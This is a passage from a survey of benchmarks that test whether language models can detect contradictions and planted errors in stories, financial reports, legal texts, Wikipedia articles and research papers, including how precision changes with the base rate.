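The human readers, nine English students, judged 50 of the stories. They missed more plot holes than the best models but raised fewer false alarms. The models often mistook ordinary storytelling for errors, such as when a character only pretended to be kind. The pairwise classifier, trained on ordinary NLI data, did badly because many pairs of sentences in a story seem to conflict when read without the events between them.

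More reasoning didn't reliably help. With higher reasoning effort, o3-mini's verdicts improved from 55% to 63%, but its combined score fell from 52% to 47%. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) has since used the yes/no version of the task to test a method for training models to reason.

Performance dropped sharply on 200 longer fairy tales, which average 2,703 words. The best model, o1, gave the right verdict for 61% of them and scored 53% when it also had to locate the error. Always answering "no error" would score 51%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdict accuracy fell from 76% on the shorter stories to 56%. Longer documents caused no such drop on ContraDoc, but most of these fairy tales are longer than ContraDoc's longest documents, and their plot holes take more inference to spot.

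The unedited stories may not all be consistent either. Ahuja and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second model call to check its answers, on 200 original fairy tales, and it flagged errors in 31% of them. Some of these may be real plot holes, which the benchmark would count as false alarms. It also flagged errors in at least 45% of model-written summaries of the same tales, and some of those were clearly real. In one original, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, and he then chases the prince. The summary left out the waking, so the dragon chased the prince while asleep.

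## Long professional documents with errors planted by experts

The longest documents in ContraDoc fill about three pages, while financial reports can run to hundreds. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner et al., 2025) introduced FIND, a benchmark of 375 professional documents with a median length of 35,000 tokens. A quarter of them are longer than 78,000 tokens. Financial experts planted one error in each document by hand, and a model has to search the whole document for it. Experts whom the researchers interviewed said that checking the tables in a comparable report takes four hours on average.

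### How the experts planted the errors

The test set has 75 documents from each of five sources:

- employment reports from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics
- presale reports, in which the rating agency S&P assesses planned bond deals
- quarterly reports by American public companies
- disclosures by school districts and other local bodies that issue bonds
- non-fiction books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library

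Another 125 documents form a development set. The planted errors are of three types.

| Type | Test documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 204 | A table gives a school district's total enrolment as 5,155, but the rows add up to 5,208 |
| Non-numeric | 63 | A company counts revenue that it will recognize after more than a year as a short-term liability |
| Structural | 108 | The text refers to Table 3 for figures on part-time work, but Table 3 covers occupations |

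Not all of these errors are self-contradictions in the sense used here. The second example conflicts with accounting standards, not with another statement in the document, and some structural errors are just missing information. FIND therefore tests a broader kind of proofreading than ContraDoc does, and much of that proofreading is arithmetic.

For each document, the researchers suggested the type of error, its location (text or table), and the distance between the conflicting passages. An expert then made the edit, marked the evidence and described the conflict, and the researchers reviewed the result. This took about two hours per error, or roughly 1,000 hours for all 500 documents.

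The experts marked the evidence for each error, which consists of the trigger (the first passage where someone reading from the top could notice the error) and the nearest earlier passages needed to see the conflict. In the enrolment table, these are the total and the figures that should add up to it. FIND has about five pieces of evidence per error on average, while ContraDoc's answer key has only the planted sentence.

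The researchers also tried to choose documents that the models had not seen in training. Most date from 2025, and the presale reports are not generally public. They searched open training datasets for sample lines from each book. These precautions are weaker for newer models, which may have been trained on the original documents or on FIND itself.

### Why models return a list

The model lists suspected errors, each with quotations and a short description. If it could name only one, it might choose a real mistake by the document's original authors, which would be scored as a miss because it isn't in the answer key.

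The scoring compares every item on the list with the planted error and keeps the best match. Let D be one of N documents, I its planted error and M(D) the model's list:

score = (1/N) Σ max { λ(Î, I) : Î ∈ M(D) }

In the main measure, λ is 1 if an LLM judge decides that item Î describes the planted error, and 0 if it doesn't. If the third of four items describes the planted error, the document scores 1, and the other three items don't lower the score. The average over all documents is therefore recall.

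The judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which agreed almost completely with human graders on 200 responses from the development set (Cohen's kappa of 0.96). It is told to accept incomplete or even wrong quotations if the answer makes clear that the model found the error. A stricter measure compares the model's quotations with the experts' evidence character by character. GPT-5 averaged 33% on this measure, compared with 64% on the main one.

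A model can raise a score based only on recall by listing more suspected errors. The prompt discourages this with a warning that every answer will be graded. OpenAI's o3 listed about two suspected errors per document, GPT-5 about three and Gemini 2.5 Pro about five. Dividing recall by these numbers puts the planted error at about 28% of o3's suggestions, 20% of GPT-5's and 12% of Gemini's.

These percentages are not precision, because some of the other suggestions were real errors. Calculating precision would require an expert to check every suggestion, which the researchers did only for a sample of GPT-5's. FIND also can't give a false-positive rate, because every test document contains an error.

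### Scores from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5

Kensho, the employer of Lovering and colleagues, later added newer models in *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026). The table shows the share of planted errors that three models found.

| Source | Mean length in tokens | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment reports | 10,000 | 88% | 87% | 92% |
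| Presale reports | 12,000 | 71% | 67% | 83% |
| Quarterly reports | 63,000 | 61% | 73% | 84% |
| Books | 109,000 | 45% | 52% | 63% |
| Bond disclosures | 123,000 | 40% | 43% | 60% |
| All | 63,000 | 61% | 64% | 76% |

The overall difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 is too small to be statistically significant. With 75 documents per source, chance could move most of the individual figures by about ten points. GPT-5.5's 12-point lead over GPT-5 is more convincing because GPT-5.5 scored higher on all five sources. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini also scored slightly higher than GPT-5, at 67%.

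Nobody appears to have published a FIND score for a model newer than GPT-5.5. Lovering and colleagues didn't measure how many of the planted errors human reviewers would find, so it's unclear whether an expert would find more or fewer than 76% of them in four hours.

### The effects of length, type and position

Models did worse on longer documents. In a regression that controls for source and type of error, the scores of both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 2.6 points for every additional 10,000 tokens. The drop for the other nine models ranged from 1.0 to 4.3 points.

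Running out of room to answer doesn't explain this. GPT-5 used 11,000 tokens per document on average, out of an allowance of 20,000.

The sources also differ in ways other than length. GPT-5 did slightly better on quarterly reports than on presale reports, even though presale reports are about a fifth as long. Among documents under 10,000 tokens, the 11 models averaged 72% on employment reports and 43% on presale reports. Lovering and colleagues suggest that employment reports are easier because they have few tables and simple analysis.

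The decline may not be steady either. On quarterly reports, the models averaged 44% at 20,000 to 30,000 tokens and 26% at 30,000 to 40,000, with no clear further decline after that. The six reports over 100,000 tokens averaged 22%. These groups are small. Planting the same error in a full document and a shortened version would separate the effect of length from whatever else makes long reports difficult.

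GPT-5 found 68% of numeric errors, 70% of non-numeric ones and 54% of structural ones. GPT-5 mini found 60%, 56% and 31%, a larger drop on structural errors. Structural errors may be harder because the model has to notice that something is missing, or check a reference against a table many pages away.

FIND is less useful for showing where in a document models miss errors. The evidence is on average 30% of the way through, and most errors are in the first half, because the researchers didn't ask the experts to vary the position. A model that read only the first half of each document could still find many of them. Kensho reports that models have trouble with evidence that appears late in a document, but gives no figures.

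The limit on input length adds to this problem. To save money and computing power, the researchers gave the models at most 105,000 tokens per document, which shortened up to 83 of the 375 documents. This removed evidence from only two documents, and only for the Gemma models, two open models from Google. The limit therefore left almost all the errors detectable but removed a lot of text the models would have had to search. Scores on books and bond disclosures might have been lower if the models had read the longest ones in full.

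### Errors that nobody planted

Kensho reports that the models at first seemed to be missing the planted errors, but many of their suggestions turned out to be real mistakes in the original documents. The researchers then had people grade GPT-5's unmatched suggestions on 25 documents from each of eight sources. Five were the sources in FIND, and a sixth was a set of financial reports in which analysts had already found errors. The other two were sets of computational linguistics papers from arXiv. One was a general sample, and the other contained papers whose authors had corrected an inconsistency in a later version.

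The financial experts who planted FIND's errors graded the financial documents and books, and two of the researchers graded the papers. The second column of figures includes suggestions that were helpful but didn't identify a strict inconsistency.

| Documents | Judged real | Judged real or helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Employment reports | 65.1% | 69.8% |
| Presale reports | 46.2% | 70.8% |
| Quarterly reports | 42.4% | 64.4% |
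| Bond disclosures | 65.7% | 74.7% |
| Books | 43.3% | 53.3% |
| Financial reports with known errors | 50.5% | 56.6% |
| Papers, general sample | 72.1% | 91.9% |
| Papers with a known error | 70.1% | 90.7% |

On the 50 papers, the graders judged 136 of 196 suggestions to be real inconsistencies that the authors had missed, not counting 12 errors that the authors had already corrected. In one paper, a table gave a precision of 43.24, a recall of 48.07 and an F1 of 63.66, which is impossible because F1 always lies between precision and recall. Kensho puts the average at about one undiscovered inconsistency per financial document and three per research paper.

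The graders often disagreed about what counts as a real error. Before they discussed their answers, the financial experts agreed on only 58.8% of suggestions (kappa 0.31), and the two researchers agreed on 67.8%. Most of the errors were probably minor. None of the errors in the papers changed the conclusions, and some papers were not final versions.

Lovering and colleagues also tried the method on a draft of their own paper, after deliberately misstating the best models' recall as 55%. Gemini 2.5 Pro found this error and GPT-5 didn't, but together they found five real problems that the authors had missed. Gemini also flagged the claim that the best models miss "almost half" of the errors, because GPT-5 misses 36%. The authors considered the wording fair and kept it in the abstract, published in July 2026. Whether this is an inconsistency depends on how loosely one reads "almost", which helps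 to explain why the graders disagreed.

The December 2025 version of the paper still contains a clearer error. Its main results table gives OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b an overall score of 6%, but the breakdown by type gives it 27% on numeric errors, 38% on non-numeric errors and 6% on structural errors, or about 23% overall. In the main table, the scores of the two gpt-oss models seem to be swapped with those of the two Gemma models.

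### Errors that people had already found

Two of the sets test whether models can detect errors that people had already found in real documents. One contains 25 papers in which authors had corrected an inconsistency, and GPT-5 detected it in 12 of them. The other contains 45 financial reports with errors found by analysts, and GPT-5 detected only three. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on these reports, with five, although it scored only 39% on FIND.

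Most of the errors in these reports are wrong sums in long tables, and they have 19 pieces of evidence on average. This may explain much of the gap between 7% on these reports and GPT-5's 68% on FIND's numeric errors. The errors that experts planted in FIND were evidently easier to detect than those the analysts had found. High recall on planted errors therefore doesn't guarantee high recall on natural ones, even when experts in the field plant them.

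GPT-5 found few of the errors on the analysts' list, but about half of its other suggestions were real errors. Because the two sets of errors overlap so little, the reports probably contain others that neither the analysts nor the model found, which would make even the combined list an incomplete answer key.

### What this means for documents labelled consistent

Many benchmarks, including ContraDoc and FlawedFictions, treat unedited documents as consistent, so they count a real error that a detector finds in one as a false positive. If 20 of 100 unedited documents contain a real contradiction, a perfect detector would flag those 20 and get a false-positive rate of 20%, while a detector that never flags anything would get 0%.

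This matters more in longer documents. GPT-5 found about one unplanted error per financial document, or one per 63,000 tokens on average, and about one per 8,000 tokens in the papers. If ContraDoc's articles and stories had errors at similar rates, between 2% and 12% of 1,000-token documents would contain one that GPT-5 could find. That would be too few to explain GPT-4o's 40% false-positive rate, but it could explain much of GPT-4's 6%. The estimate is rough because GPT-5 misses some errors and short news articles contain far fewer figures than financial reports.

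Asking only whether a document contains an error would be close to useless for documents as long as FIND's, because many of them contain errors even before editing. A model could also correctly answer yes because of a different error, so FIND gives credit only for finding the planted one.

### Contradictions that language models plant in legal and financial text

Using language models to plant the errors is much cheaper than paying experts for 1,000 hours. In *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) generated 50 short legal documents for a fictional aerospace company. Some contradict themselves, and others contradict another document.

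The model plants a self-contradiction using three prompts. It first picks a specific factual sentence from the document, then writes a direct contradiction without softening words such as "however" or "may". Finally, it works the contradiction into the document and keeps the original sentence. In one example, unauthorized disclosure of sensitive information is a breach from March 1, 2024 in one passage, but only from May 15 in another. A filter rejects documents whose perplexity rises by more than about 5%. Human reviewers who rated the results for qualities such as fluency noticed the contradictions in only 43% of cases.

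Mantravadi and colleagues compared three detectors on 100 pairs of sentences from these documents. One was an NLI classifier, another was GPT-4o, and the third combined the two, following whichever was more confident when they disagreed. The published percentages imply that 38 of the pairs were real contradictions:

| Detector | Contradictions found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| NLI classifier | 31 of 38 | 52 |
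| GPT-4o | 29 of 38 | 10 |
| Combined | 34 of 38 | 4 |

The combined detector had a recall of 89.5%, compared with GPT-5's 64% on FIND, but its task was much easier. Each of the 100 pairs had been flagged by at least one detector or contained a planted contradiction. Most of the search was therefore already done, and the test excluded any unplanted contradiction that all three detectors missed. An earlier filter had also removed numbers, bullet points and sentences under ten words, where many of FIND's numeric errors would be.

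In finance, *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (Kumar, Vidyaratne and colleagues, 2026) used part of SBID-FD, a synthetic benchmark of 5,940 passages with a median length of only 87 words. Language models wrote the passages in the style of company filings, planted the inconsistencies and checked the results, with no human labelling.

This study tests whether a model can classify inconsistencies, not whether it can detect them. Every passage contains an inconsistency, and the model has to say which of 11 types it is. In one example, a company requires safety certification for all frontline staff but lets non-supervisory staff decide whether to take part, which is a conflict between policies. GPT-5.4 named the right type for 61.3% of passages. A much smaller classifier trained on the task scored 61.9%, and always choosing the most common type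 would score 13.5%.

Knowing where the conflict is helped the small classifier. When Kumar and colleagues gave a version of it the two conflicting statements along with the passage, its accuracy was 65.3%. With statements that another model had picked out, accuracy was 63.3%. With unrelated statements, it fell to about 51%, so the benefit came from having the right ones.

Even when given the right statements, the classifier was wrong about a third of the time. Some of those errors may come from overlap between the conflict types, since it labelled a fifth of factual conflicts as temporal when the statements were selected automatically. The earlier statement was harder to pick out than the one that conflicts with it. GPT-5.4's score may be slightly inflated because a related model, GPT-5-mini, helped generate the data.

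Two other benchmarks test errors in financial material more generally. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents FinED-Bench, which has more than 900 documents from 2025, covering nine financial scenarios and three levels of complexity. Models including GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B struggled, especially at the highest level, although further training significantly improved the weaker ones. GPT-4o is well behind the models that lead on FIND, so these results may understate what newer models can do. *SEC-FinTables* (2026) uses 103,395 tables, some real and some with inserted errors, and finds that current models are only partly competent at detecting logical inconsistencies.

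### Conflicting facts in long texts

In all these tests, the model is told to look for errors or told that it has been given one. Another design inserts conflicting facts into a long text and asks an ordinary question about them. *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack* (Kurfali and Östling, 2025) used this design and, according to Lovering and colleagues, found that models frequently detected the conflict. The question makes the search easier by indicating which facts matter.

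*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports much worse results with a similar design. The text gives two different names as the answer to a question. With texts of about 1,000 words, the models almost always gave one name without mentioning the other. With texts of about 25,000 words, some models more often gave neither.

The prompt included an instruction to answer with only a full name, which discouraged the models from mentioning a conflict. Without that instruction, they reported more of the conflicts, but still fewer than half. The results could also understate how many conflicts the models notice, because a model may notice both names and simply choose one.

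The longer texts are about as long as the median FIND document. The two tests use different models and different kinds of conflict, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But a model that finds most planted errors when asked to proofread a report may still answer a question from the same report without pointing out a contradiction.

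## Contradictions already present in published text

FIND tests the detection of planted errors, but GPT-5 also found real mistakes in it. Other benchmarks consist entirely of real mistakes, the kind a detector has to find in practice. Someone had to notice these mistakes before they could be included, so each benchmark is biased towards those its editors, reviewers or software could detect.

### Wikipedia articles that editors tagged

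Wikipedia editors can add a notice to an article that contradicts itself. *WikiContradiction* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2021) searched every revision of every English-language article up to March 2020 and found this notice in 2,321 articles. In 1,105 of them, a later revision no longer carried it. Each of these articles supplies two examples, with the revision carrying the notice labelled contradictory and the later one consistent. The researchers discarded the other 1,216 articles, where nobody had resolved the contradiction.

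Both versions of an article have the same subject and probably much of the same wording, so a detector can't succeed by learning which subjects are often tagged. The "consistent" label is less reliable, because an editor may fix one contradiction and leave another, or remove the tag without fixing anything.

The tags also cover only some of Wikipedia's contradictions. Experienced editors added most of the tags (87% of the taggers had made more than 1,000 edits), but fewer than 1% of articles have one, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that many contradictions go untagged. An editor who knows which of two statements is right can correct the article instead of tagging it, so the tagged cases probably include a high share of contradictions that take some research to resolve.

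One tagged article gave both Lakewood and Renton, Washington, as a musician's birthplace. A more doubtful example is an article about a pink suit worn by Jacqueline Kennedy, which reported that experts had long debated whether the suit was a genuine Chanel and that several sources thought it was a copy. Both statements can be true, since the article only reports what other people thought.

Hsu and colleagues' detector converts each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For every pair of sentences in the same paragraph, it joins the two vectors, tᵢ and tⱼ, to the difference between them and calculates a probability of contradiction:

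pᵢⱼ = softmax(W [tᵢ, tⱼ, |tᵢ − tⱼ|])

W is a set of learned weights, and softmax turns the result into probabilities. The detector then uses the ten most suspicious pairs together to classify the article as self-contradictory or not. It had learned to compare sentences by training on the photo-caption dataset of Bowman and colleagues and on that dataset's successor.

On a balanced test set, the model that compares pairs had an accuracy of 63.1%, compared with 58.0% for the best classifier that read the article without comparing pairs. The researchers also varied the share of contradictory articles. The last column was calculated for comparison.

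| Contradictory articles | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 for flagging every article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63.2% | 62.9% | 63.0% | 66.7% |
| 30% | 43.0% | 64.6% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 61.9% | 23.3% | 18.2% |

When one article in ten was contradictory, six of every seven of the detector's flags were wrong. The paper reports recall as 62.9% in one table and 63.9% in another. The detector also misses any conflict between paragraphs, such as one between an article's introduction and a later section. These scores are five years old and a poor guide to current models.

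*WikiContradict* (2024) later used the same kind of tag, along with tags for articles that contradict other articles. It has 253 instances, and its data format includes a field for whether the editor's tag was valid.

### Searching all of Wikipedia for conflicts

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, note that editors have since resolved many of the tagged cases. They built a system called CLAIRE to find conflicts that nobody had tagged. It takes a single fact from an article and looks for anything in Wikipedia that contradicts it:

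1. A language model searches for relevant passages and reads the results.
2. It decides what to look for next, for up to ten steps. It can also ask for an explanation of a technical term, or for help in telling apart people and things with the same name.
3. It gives the fact an inconsistency score between 0 and 1 and shows the evidence to a person, who decides whether the conflict is real.

For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer said that his colleague Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936. The article on Costa said he was born in February 1902, which would have made him 34.

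Most of these conflicts, including this one, are between articles, so they are self-contradictions in the sense used here only if all of Wikipedia counts as one document. Finding them also requires searching millions of articles, whereas the detectors described earlier take the whole text as input.

To estimate how common such conflicts are, Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts sampled at random from English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample. The researchers call this a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed some conflicts. Because the sample is small, the 99% confidence interval is wide, from 1.6% to 5.0%. A safe estimate is that at least 1.6% of facts conflict with another, and the true share is probably higher.

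The paper also gives rates by subject, such as 17.7% for history and 5.6% for mathematics. These rates count unconfirmed flags, and they are hard to reconcile with an overall flag rate of 6.3% (44 of 700).

To build WikiCollide, the researchers started with 89,300 facts from important articles. They ran a simple search with a small language model, GPT-4o mini, and kept the 1,880 facts for which it found an apparent conflict. Annotators discarded facts that a model had extracted badly, then judged the remaining 955 with the help of CLAIRE's evidence and confirmed a conflict for 331.

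The table shows how three detectors, all using GPT-4o, did on the 478 test facts. The retrieve-and-verify detector collects passages and judges them together, while the NLI pipeline judges each passage separately and flags the fact if any passage contradicts it. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and F1.

| Detector | AUC | Accuracy | Conflicts found | Consistent facts wrongly flagged |
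|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE | 75.1% | 69.3% | 86% | 42% |
| Retrieve-and-verify | 73.0% | 69.0% | 87% | 43% |
| NLI pipeline | 72.2% | 67.0% | 95% | 52% |

The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. Always answering "consistent" would score 59%.

CLAIRE wrongly flagged 42% of the consistent facts in WikiCollide, but among the 700 random facts it wrongly flagged only 21 of the 677 with no confirmed conflict, or about 3%. CLAIRE may have used a different threshold on the random facts, but the gap is probably mainly due to how WikiCollide was filtered. GPT-4o mini had already flagged every consistent fact in it as contradictory, so the benchmark contains mostly difficult cases. For example, one article gives the value of the five-cent subway fare of 1904 as $2 in 2023 money and another gives $1.70, a difference the annotators attributed to rounding.

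WikiCollide also can't contain any conflict that the filter's simple search missed. If CLAIRE later failed to show annotators the relevant passage for a fact, they probably labelled that fact consistent, which would favour CLAIRE in the comparison.

CLAIRE seems more useful as an aid to editors than as an automatic detector. In a trial, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with other tools of their choice.

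### Inconsistencies that peer reviewers noticed

Peer reviewers of scientific papers often point out that a figure doesn't match the text. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou et al., 2025) collects such comments from public reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024 and 2025. Authors usually fix these problems when they reply to reviewers, so it uses only rejected or withdrawn papers whose authors hadn't replied, which left 18,009 of the 120,329 reviews.

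A language model extracted 6,056 possible inconsistencies from those reviews, and one of the researchers checked them against the papers. The final benchmark has 384 inconsistencies from 353 papers. Each had to be factual, significant, and recognizable without deep expertise in the subject, with both conflicting parts visible in the paper. The benchmark leaves out any inconsistencies the reviewers overlooked.

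About 24% of the inconsistencies are within a single figure and 22% between a figure and the text. A few are not contradictions between two statements; in one chart, for instance, the error bars for a count extend below zero, though a count can't be negative.

The benchmark has three multiple-choice tasks, each with four options, so guessing would score 25%. The model has to identify the inconsistency, choose a way to fix it, or match a figure or table with the one it conflicts with. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the highest average score across all tasks at 53.9%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.8%.

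The models did worse when they had to read more of the paper. These are the results for naming the inconsistency:

| Model | Relevant parts only | Whole pages | Whole paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 63.8% | 58.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 54.7% | 39.8% |
| GLM 4.5V, an open model | 51.8% | 45.8% | 40.9% |

For the last column, the researchers combined all the pages into five images, so some of the drop may come from small print.

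Multiple choice is easier than open search because the paper always contains an inconsistency and one of the four options describes it. The model only has to check those options, and it can't raise a false alarm on a consistent paper. The options can also give away the answer. When Selch and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro only the question and options, without the paper, it still chose correctly 61.2% of the time.

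To remove these clues, they rewrote the options in a fixed format with separate fields for the claim and the evidence against it. This lowered Gemini's accuracy without the paper to 37.8%. The scores in the table use this format, so Gemini scored only two points higher with the whole paper than without it.

Eight researchers who answered a sample of the questions in ordinary wording scored 27.5% without the paper, 77.5% with the relevant parts and 65.0% with the whole paper. Gemini scored 83.8% with the whole paper and ordinary wording, but it also scored 70.1% without the paper. Much of its apparent lead over people therefore came from the wording of the options.

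Selch and colleagues also had models describe the inconsistency in their own words. Between 40% and 62% of the descriptions by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 3 out of 5, depending on which LLM judge graded them and whether the judge was given the relevant parts of the paper. The judges disagreed too much for the researchers to adopt this format, and some were biased towards models from their own family.

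### Errors that authors admitted

SPOT comes closer to open search. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected errors from authors' explanations of why they withdrew a paper and from PubPeer, a website where readers criticize published research. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it and a reader could detect it from the paper alone. This left 91 errors in 83 papers, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction.

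Of the 91 errors in SPOT, 18 are data inconsistencies, where values in the text, tables and figures don't match. Another 37 are faulty equations or proofs, and 27 are duplicated or manipulated images. Because only about a fifth of the errors are internal contradictions, SPOT's overall scores mostly measure other skills.

The model reads the whole paper and lists every error it finds, with a location and description. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1%. It suggested nearly four errors per paper, and 6.1% of them were on the answer key (its precision). Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall was 10.1%.

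The published results allow a rough estimate of how many data inconsistencies o3 found. Over four attempts, it found 37.8% of all errors at least once, including 62.6% of those in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. These figures imply that it found about 11 of the other 27 errors, 18 of which are data inconsistencies.

Long papers made errors harder to find here too. When the researchers gave the models only the page with the error, for 36 errors outside the equation category, recall rose by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8.5 points for o3.

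SPOT counts every suggestion outside its answer key as wrong. Son and colleagues defend this with expert reviews of a few papers, which found only one real error missing from the key, a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres. In the FIND study, however, graders judged most of GPT-5's unmatched suggestions on research papers to be real inconsistencies. GPT-5 is a newer model, and those graders also accepted minor errors. SPOT's precision figures could therefore be much too low for a newer model that finds small mistakes the papers' authors never acknowledged.

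### How natural contradictions differ from planted ones

Numerical conflicts are common in the natural collections and make up 54.7% of the contradictions in WikiCollide. In two fifths of these, the values differ by one, often in a date. In ContraDoc, where GPT-4 wrote the contradictions, only 14% are numeric. WikiCollide has no category for conflicts of emotion or opinion, which are common in ContraDoc.

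Part of this difference comes from the texts, since encyclopedias describe few emotions that could be contradicted. The collection method also matters, because two people can easily agree that 1902 and 1907 are different years but are less likely to agree that a doctor's praise conflicts with a later remark. A collection that requires confirmation leaves out contradictions that are hard to confirm, so their absence doesn't prove that they are rare.

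There is little direct evidence on whether a model does worse on natural contradictions than on planted ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a language model planted contradictions in research papers, and every automated review system tested did worse on real mistakes than on the planted contradictions. GPT-5 likewise found a far smaller share of the errors analysts had noticed in real financial reports than of the errors planted in FIND.

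*Beyond Imitation* acknowledges that planted errors may be easier because the added text reads unnaturally. Natural errors have also survived at least one check by their authors, which removes many of the obvious ones. But natural errors may also differ in kind from planted ones, as they did in the financial reports. A fair comparison would match error type, document length and the distance between the conflicting passages.

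Scores from separate benchmarks can't fill this gap. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and Payan, 2025) used language models to insert serious errors into 713 copies of research papers, and GPT-5 identified 39.1% of them when allowed ten guesses. That is almost twice o3's recall on SPOT, but the models, the kinds of error and the number of guesses all differ. PRISMM-Bench's 53.9% is even less comparable, because random guessing would score 25% on that benchmark but close to zero in an open search.

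### Why recall is hard to measure

Benchmarks can measure recall on natural errors only against the known ones, because nobody knows how many a text contains. If a report contains 20 contradictions and reviewers noticed eight, a detector that finds six of those eight has a measured recall of 75%. If it finds none of the other 12, its true recall is 30%.

The overlap between two independent searches gives a rough estimate of the total. Suppose one reader finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reader found half of the first reader's errors, which suggests that the 10 errors on the second list are about half of the total. In general, if the lists have n₁ and n₂ errors and share m, the estimated total is

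N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

which gives 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The estimate assumes that every error is equally easy to find. In practice, both readers tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, so the lists overlap too much and the estimated total is too low.

The estimate for Wikipedia has the same problem. CLAIRE found 86% of the conflicts in WikiCollide, so dividing 3.3% by 0.86 would raise the estimated share of conflicting facts to 3.8%. But WikiCollide contains only conflicts that a simpler search had already found, and CLAIRE probably misses more of the harder-to-find ones. The true share could be well above 3.8%, and a benchmark built this way can't be used to estimate the difference.

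## What a balanced score implies for a whole transcript

In most of the dialogue tests, half the items are contradictory, but in a real conversation an assistant may contradict itself once in a hundred replies or not at all. A detector's precision depends heavily on how common contradictions are, so its precision on a balanced test is a poor estimate of its precision in ordinary conversations until recalculated for a realistic base rate.

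### Precision when contradictions are rare

Let π be the base rate, r the detector's recall and f its false-positive rate. Out of N replies, πN are contradictory and the detector flags πrN of them. The other (1 − π)N are consistent, and it wrongly flags (1 − π)fN of those. This gives:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

As a judge on the balanced *VISTA* test, GPT-5 had 91.6% precision, 86.8% recall and an 8% false-positive rate. If it checked 10,000 replies, 100 of them contradictory, it would find 87 of the contradictions and raise about 790 false alarms, so its precision would be 10%. If 4.3% of the replies were contradictory, its precision would be 33%.

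The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that a reply is contradictory, π/(1 − π), multiplied by r/f, the ratio of recall to false-positive rate. GPT-5's ratio is about 11. At a base rate of 1%, it would need a ratio of 99 for half its flags to be right. At the same recall, that requires a false-positive rate below 0.9%.

The formula can also be used to calculate a detector's false-positive rate from its precision, its recall and the base rate. Nie and colleagues ran their DECODE-trained detector on unselected chatbot conversations, in which 381 of 8,933 utterances (4.3%) were contradictions. Its recall was 74.3% and its precision 23.9%, which implies a false-positive rate of 10.5%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision on a balanced test would be 88%.

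Probably only about half of those 8,933 utterances were the bots'. If so, the base rate was 8.5%, the false-positive rate 22% and the balanced precision 77%. That assumption fits better with the published finding that the detector flagged 22.9% of bot utterances, since its flags amount to only 13% of all the utterances.

### Why the false-positive rate may change

These calculations assume that recall and the false-positive rate are the same on ordinary turns as on the test. Nie and colleagues' results allow a check of this assumption, because their balanced chatbot test has almost the same number of contradictions from the same conversations. If recall was also 74.3% there, the published accuracy of 84.69% implies a false-positive rate of 4.9%. On ordinary turns the rate was at least twice that, and probably more than four times. Predicting precision on the full conversations from the balanced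 score would have given 40% or 59%, depending on the base rate, but the actual precision was 24%.

Part of the increase may come from ambiguous replies, which apparently counted as consistent in the full conversations unless all three annotators saw a contradiction.

The false-positive rate can also fall. CLAIRE's was lower on randomly chosen Wikipedia facts than on a benchmark of suspicious cases. GPT-5's 8% may likewise overstate its rate on ordinary replies, because an earlier detector had flagged the consistent replies in its test as suspicious. Many ordinary replies, such as thanks or a question to the user, also contain little that could conflict with anything.

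On the other hand, long conversations contain more earlier statements that a detector could misread, and more changes of plan that look like contradictions. Recall may also fall if the conflicting statements are further apart or harder to recognize than those in the test.

Even if nothing changed, a test of this size couldn't measure the false-positive rate precisely. GPT-5 raised 20 false alarms on 250 consistent dialogues, which is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 12%. At a base rate of 1%, its precision could therefore be from 7% to 14%. A detector that raised no false alarms on the same dialogues could still have a false-positive rate of 1.2%. With GPT-5's recall, its precision at the same base rate would then be 42%.

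### How often current models contradict themselves

The base rate for current assistants is also uncertain. The closest measurement comes from model-written fiction. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, then used OpenAI's o4-mini to search the stories for inconsistencies.

| Model | Average length in words | Errors reported per story | Errors reported per 10,000 words |
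|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |

At most 9% of GPT-5's stories had a reported error. If models made errors at the same rate per word in 300-word chat replies, about 0.3% of GPT-5's replies and 1.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's would contain one. So 1% is a plausible figure for the examples here, though it wasn't measured on chat. The counts also include errors that are not self-contradictions, such as an iPhone in Victorian London or an abandoned plot line.

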